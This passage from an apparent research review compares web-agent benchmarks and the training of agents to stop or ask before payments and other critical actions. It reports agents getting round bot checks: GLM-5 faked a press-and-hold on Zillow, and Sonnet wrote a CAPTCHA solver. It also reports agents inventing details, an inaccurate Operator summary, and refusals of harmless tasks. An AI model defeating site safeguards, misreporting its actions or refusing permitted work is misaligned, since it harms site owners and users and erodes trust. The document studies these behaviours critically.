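Zhang and colleagues report that safety policies sometimes led agents to refuse harmless tasks that had real consequences. Such refusals could account for many of GPT-5.4's early exits, but the paper doesn't give refusal counts by model, and some runs may have failed for technical reasons.

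### Why runs failed

The researchers read 26 of Sonnet's failed runs and labelled what went wrong. Some runs have more than one label.

| Problem | Runs |
|---|---|
| A check for bots blocked the agent | 8 |
| The agent stopped before the final submission | 7 |
| The agent got stuck logging in or signing up | 5 |
| The agent chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| The agent looped on a page that kept changing | 3 |
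| The agent invented details | 2 |

More practice might have helped with the logins and the early stops, which together make up 12 of the 29 labels. It's less likely to help with bot checks.

Two of these labels are open to question. One of the seven early stops is the skincare order that the benchmark's software may have cut short. One of the four wrong products is an order of 20 Chicken McNuggets, which the researchers marked down because the human reference had two boxes of ten, although the task as printed asks for a 20-piece.

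However, for six of the eight models, many failed runs reached the final confirmation step and stopped there. The cause could be training data that always ends at that step, deliberate training to ask first, or a technical problem with the last button. A researcher could separate these causes by training two copies of a model, one with completed checkouts and one without, and giving both the same instructions about permission.

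ClawBench's instructions also penalise caution. The prompt gives the agent the user's "full authorization" to log in, create accounts and submit forms, and tells it not to ask for confirmation. If a task requires payment and the agent doesn't click the payment button, the judge should fail the run. An agent that always hands back control before paying would fail every such task, even if it had filled the cart correctly.

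Awadallah and colleagues made the opposite choice when they revised their own benchmark, WebTailBench. The original scoring penalised agents for stopping at a form for customer details, even if they could only have continued by making those details up. The revised version counts stopping there as a success. An agent can therefore be marked down on one benchmark and given credit on the other for the same behaviour.

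### Scores for newer models

By June 2026, the ClawBench project had a second set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms, with more shopping, forms and pages behind logins. The scoring has two stages. Software checks whether the agent sent the right kind of final request, and a model then checks whether its contents match the instructions. Under the lenient rule, the contents pass if nothing contradicts the instructions. Under the strict rule, anything ambiguous fails. Zhang and colleagues give these results for the four best models using the same agent software:

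| Model | Sent the final request | Passed the lenient check | Passed the strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 44.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 35.4% | 18.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.5% | 34.6% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 43.9% | 33.9% | 12.3% |

Comparing 44.6% with Sonnet's earlier 33.3% doesn't measure progress, because the tasks, the software and the scoring all changed. GPT-5.5's result still makes it less likely that OpenAI's models were unable to handle checkouts. Models released since then may score higher.

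The gap between the columns is a good reason to have agents ask before they submit. Opus 4.7 sent the final request in 71 tasks, and in 13 of them the request's contents failed even the lenient check. Without the interception, about one in five of its submissions could have been a mistaken order, booking or application. A user who saw the details first might have caught some of these.

### Bot checks, login walls and pop-ups

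Bot checks stopped agents on Instacart, Zillow and Indeed, among other sites. Websites can often recognise an agent by how it types. The people in Zhang and colleagues' recordings left 191 to 271 milliseconds between keystrokes, while the agents left 3 to 16. The agents also produced no continuous mouse movement. An agent that had learned to complete checkouts could therefore still be blocked.

Some agents recognised a bot check but didn't stop. On Zillow, GLM-5 met a button that visitors must press and hold to show they are human. It simulated a three-second press, sent the page artificial touch and mouse events, and then moved to another rental site. Sonnet met a CAPTCHA on Overleaf, a site for writing documents, and spent part of its run writing a program to solve it instead of doing the task.

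This supports rules like the one Pahuja and colleagues gave their agents, to stop at CAPTCHAs and login prompts. Handing a CAPTCHA to the user would usually save time, and the agent would avoid trying to defeat a check the site put there on purpose. Other sites required a one-time code, a confirmed email address or billing details already on file. A user can often supply these in seconds, but an agent without access to the user's phone can't get past a texted code, however well trained it is.

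There is much less evidence about ordinary pop-ups. Awadallah and colleagues ran Fara-7B on 13 tasks with phishing attempts and other traps. It avoided harm in nine. It closed malicious pop-ups by pressing Escape, and it stopped when a page requested a permission or a passkey, a login method that replaces a password. In the other four, it followed links to local or stored files, which the browser's sandbox blocked.

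Escape works for a pop-up that nobody needs, but not for one that requires an answer, such as a choice of delivery date. The test also doesn't show whether agents do worse because their training left pop-ups out. A builder could find out fairly cheaply by making newsletter offers and cookie banners appear at random in a sandbox, then comparing a model that had practised with them to one that hadn't.

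### Training Fara-7B to stop

Instead of leaving out every task that leads to a payment, a builder can keep the task and teach the agent where to stop. Fara-7B's training data does this with critical points. Awadallah and colleagues define one as any binding transaction or agreement for which the agent would need the user's permission to do one of the following:

- use personal or sensitive information, such as a password, an address or card details, to complete a transaction
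- communicate as a person would, for instance by sending an email or applying for a job
- do something that is hard to reverse

Two models produced the demonstrations. One operated the browser, and the other, the orchestrator, checked its progress after every action. The orchestrator answered a fixed set of questions, including whether the agent was about to reveal personal information or do something irreversible. A "yes" to that question took priority over everything else, even if the task wasn't finished.

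The software then disabled every action except stopping, rather than ending the run automatically, so that the browsing model would write down why it couldn't continue. That explanation and the stop became the last step of the demonstration. The researchers fine-tuned Fara-7B on the browsing model's reasoning and actions, so it learned to recognise when to stop without an orchestrator watching it.

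This lets an agent practise choosing a flight and filling in the dates without buying a ticket. The pipeline also included a simulated user who could give approval and let a run continue, though these extended conversations made up only a small part of the data. Even that small part is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the training data has no examples of what happens after a critical point.

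The researchers gave Fara-7B 23 test tasks on replicas of popular websites, such as buying a gift from an imitation shop. It stopped before the critical point in 19 of them, or about 83%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 63% and 93%.

In only one of the four misses, publishing a post without confirmation, did the model make the sort of mistake that the training was mainly meant to prevent. In two others, it marked an email as read, which is trivial and easy to reverse. In the fourth, it liked a post after the user had asked it to like the most recent post on their homepage. One serious miss in 23 is about 4%, but the true rate could be as high as 21%.

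A count of stops can also make an overcautious model look better than it is. An agent that stopped at the shop's home page would get a perfect score because it would never reach a critical point. A better test would also record whether the agent had done everything it could before it stopped.

### Training Fara-1.5 to ask and continue

Fara-7B hands control back to the user by ending the task. Fara-1.5 has an extra action that lets it ask the user a question and continue after the answer. Awadallah and colleagues sort tasks by three conditions: whether the user has authorised the irreversible step, given all the details of the task, and supplied the necessary personal information. Each condition can be true or false, so there are eight types of task.

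The request "Buy me a kettle" meets none of the conditions. The agent should ask which kettle the user wants and where to send it, fill in the forms, and ask again before placing the order. If the user names the kettle, gives an address and payment details, and tells the agent to place the order, the agent can do so without asking.

During data generation, a language model played the user, which created a new risk on live websites because a helpful simulated user might approve a real purchase. The researchers added another model that read each of the agent's questions before the simulated user could answer. It allowed questions about preferences and filters, such as which colour to choose. If a question would lead to a real login, registration, payment, message or booking, the pipeline stopped the run and discarded it.

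The agent could go further in the sandboxes, where it could send an email. The researchers could then compare the database before and after to check whether the agent had made the intended change and no others. Demonstrations from the sandboxes made up about 13% of the final training mixture, and another 12.5% covered filling in forms and talking to users.

Teaching a model to finish purchases might make it less likely to stop. Awadallah and colleagues repeated the critical-point test and say that all three sizes of Fara-1.5 stopped about as often as Fara-7B, but they give no figures. If they used the same 23 tasks, the test could easily have missed a moderate decline.

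Their main benchmarks don't test the conversation either, because no user is present. Whenever Fara-1.5 asks a question, the software sends a standard reply telling it to continue without inventing anything or crossing a critical point. The scores don't measure whether the agent asks clear questions or submits what the user approved. The researchers say that users in internal studies had smoother interactions and felt more in control, but they again give no figures.

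The three conditions also leave some decisions open. A user who authorises an order for a $40 kettle may not want it if delivery costs $25. Permission given at the start can't cover everything the agent finds at the checkout, so the agent should probably ask again when the price or terms differ from what the user expected.

### Searching for sensitive screens

To train an agent to stop in the right places, builders need examples of those places. Most explorers in this report try to avoid them, but *GUI agent* (Nayak, Nazeer and colleagues, 2026) describes an explorer from Huawei that looks for them. It explores phone apps, not websites, in an Android emulator (a simulated phone).

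The explorer starts from one demonstrated task. A language model writes new requests that a user might make in the same app, predicts the steps for each, and labels each screen as critical or not. A second model carries out the requests in the emulator, where it may change sensitive data. The researchers then use the recordings to train the explorer to predict steps more accurately and to find requests unlike those it has already tried.

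The reward for a request is

$$R = Q\,(S + C),$$

where $Q$ measures how new the request is, $S$ how new its steps are, and $C$ how many of its screens are critical. As printed, the formula for $C$ works out to $1 + f$, where $f$ is the share of critical screens. A request with no critical screens gets 1, and a request with nothing but critical screens gets 2.

This is a fairly weak push towards sensitive screens. It can at most double $C$, while $Q$ can vary far more. To calculate $Q$, the software groups similar requests and sets

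$$Q = e^{-m},$$

where $m$ is the number of requests in the group. A request in a group of two has a $Q$ of about 0.14, and one in a group of four has about 0.02. The explorer can therefore gain more by asking for something unusual than by asking for something sensitive.

Over three rounds of training, the explorer ran out of new requests sooner, after 160, then 100, then 70. The total reward fell from around $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-5}$, and more of the screens were not critical. Nayak and colleagues take this as a sign that few sensitive requests remained. But $Q$ can also fall because the store of past requests has grown, and the language model may have stopped producing new requests before the explorer had found all the sensitive screens. Listing an app's sensitive screens by hand and counting how many the explorer found would test this.

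The explorer also discards requests with similar wording, and the researchers acknowledge that it may therefore treat "turn on notifications" and "turn off notifications" as duplicates. The same could happen with requests to add and remove a payment card, which have very different consequences.

Nayak and colleagues want engineers to use these examples to teach agents when to hand over to the user. They don't train such an agent, so the benefit is untested. The approach fits well with Fara-7B's method, which needs a supply of tasks that reach critical points. The approach also needs a sandbox or a disposable account, because an explorer that seeks out payment screens on a live shop would be more dangerous than one that reaches them by accident.

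### Missed questions and ignored ones

Companies differ in which part of the system decides when to stop and ask the user. In OpenAI's Operator, the agent itself decided, whereas Anthropic's Claude Code uses a separate filter. Google's payment protocol only keeps records for settling disputes. These systems do different jobs, so their error rates aren't directly comparable.

The most relevant measurements are the confirmation scores in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card. The lowest score for financial transactions is 0.98. If that rate held in everyday use, an agent that placed two orders a week would place about two a year without asking the user first. The user would probably have wanted most of those orders anyway.

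An agent could avoid missing any by asking before every click, but its user would soon stop reading the questions. Let $r$ be the share of unwanted actions that the agent asks about, and $a$ the share of those questions that the user reads carefully enough to refuse. The share of unwanted actions that go through is

$$1 - ra.$$

Suppose one agent asks about every unwanted action, but asks so many other questions that its user catches only 80% of the unwanted actions and 20% go through. If another agent asks about 95% of unwanted actions and its user catches 95% of those, slightly under 10% go through. These values of $a$ are invented, and builders would have to measure the real ones with people who use an agent for weeks, rather than people who watch a recording for an hour.

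Some questions are unnecessary. An agent filling a cart with 30 groceries doesn't need permission for each item, because the user can remove any of them later. It can ask once, before placing the order, and show the items, the address and the total. The total should come directly from the checkout page, because an agent's summary can be wrong, as Operator's was when it bought the eggs.

Builders can also have software ask for the user's approval, rather than rely on the agent to do it. The software that blocks a final request in ClawBench could instead hold it, show the user its contents, and release it if they agree. Someone would still have to identify the request in advance, but for a large shop that might take only a few minutes.
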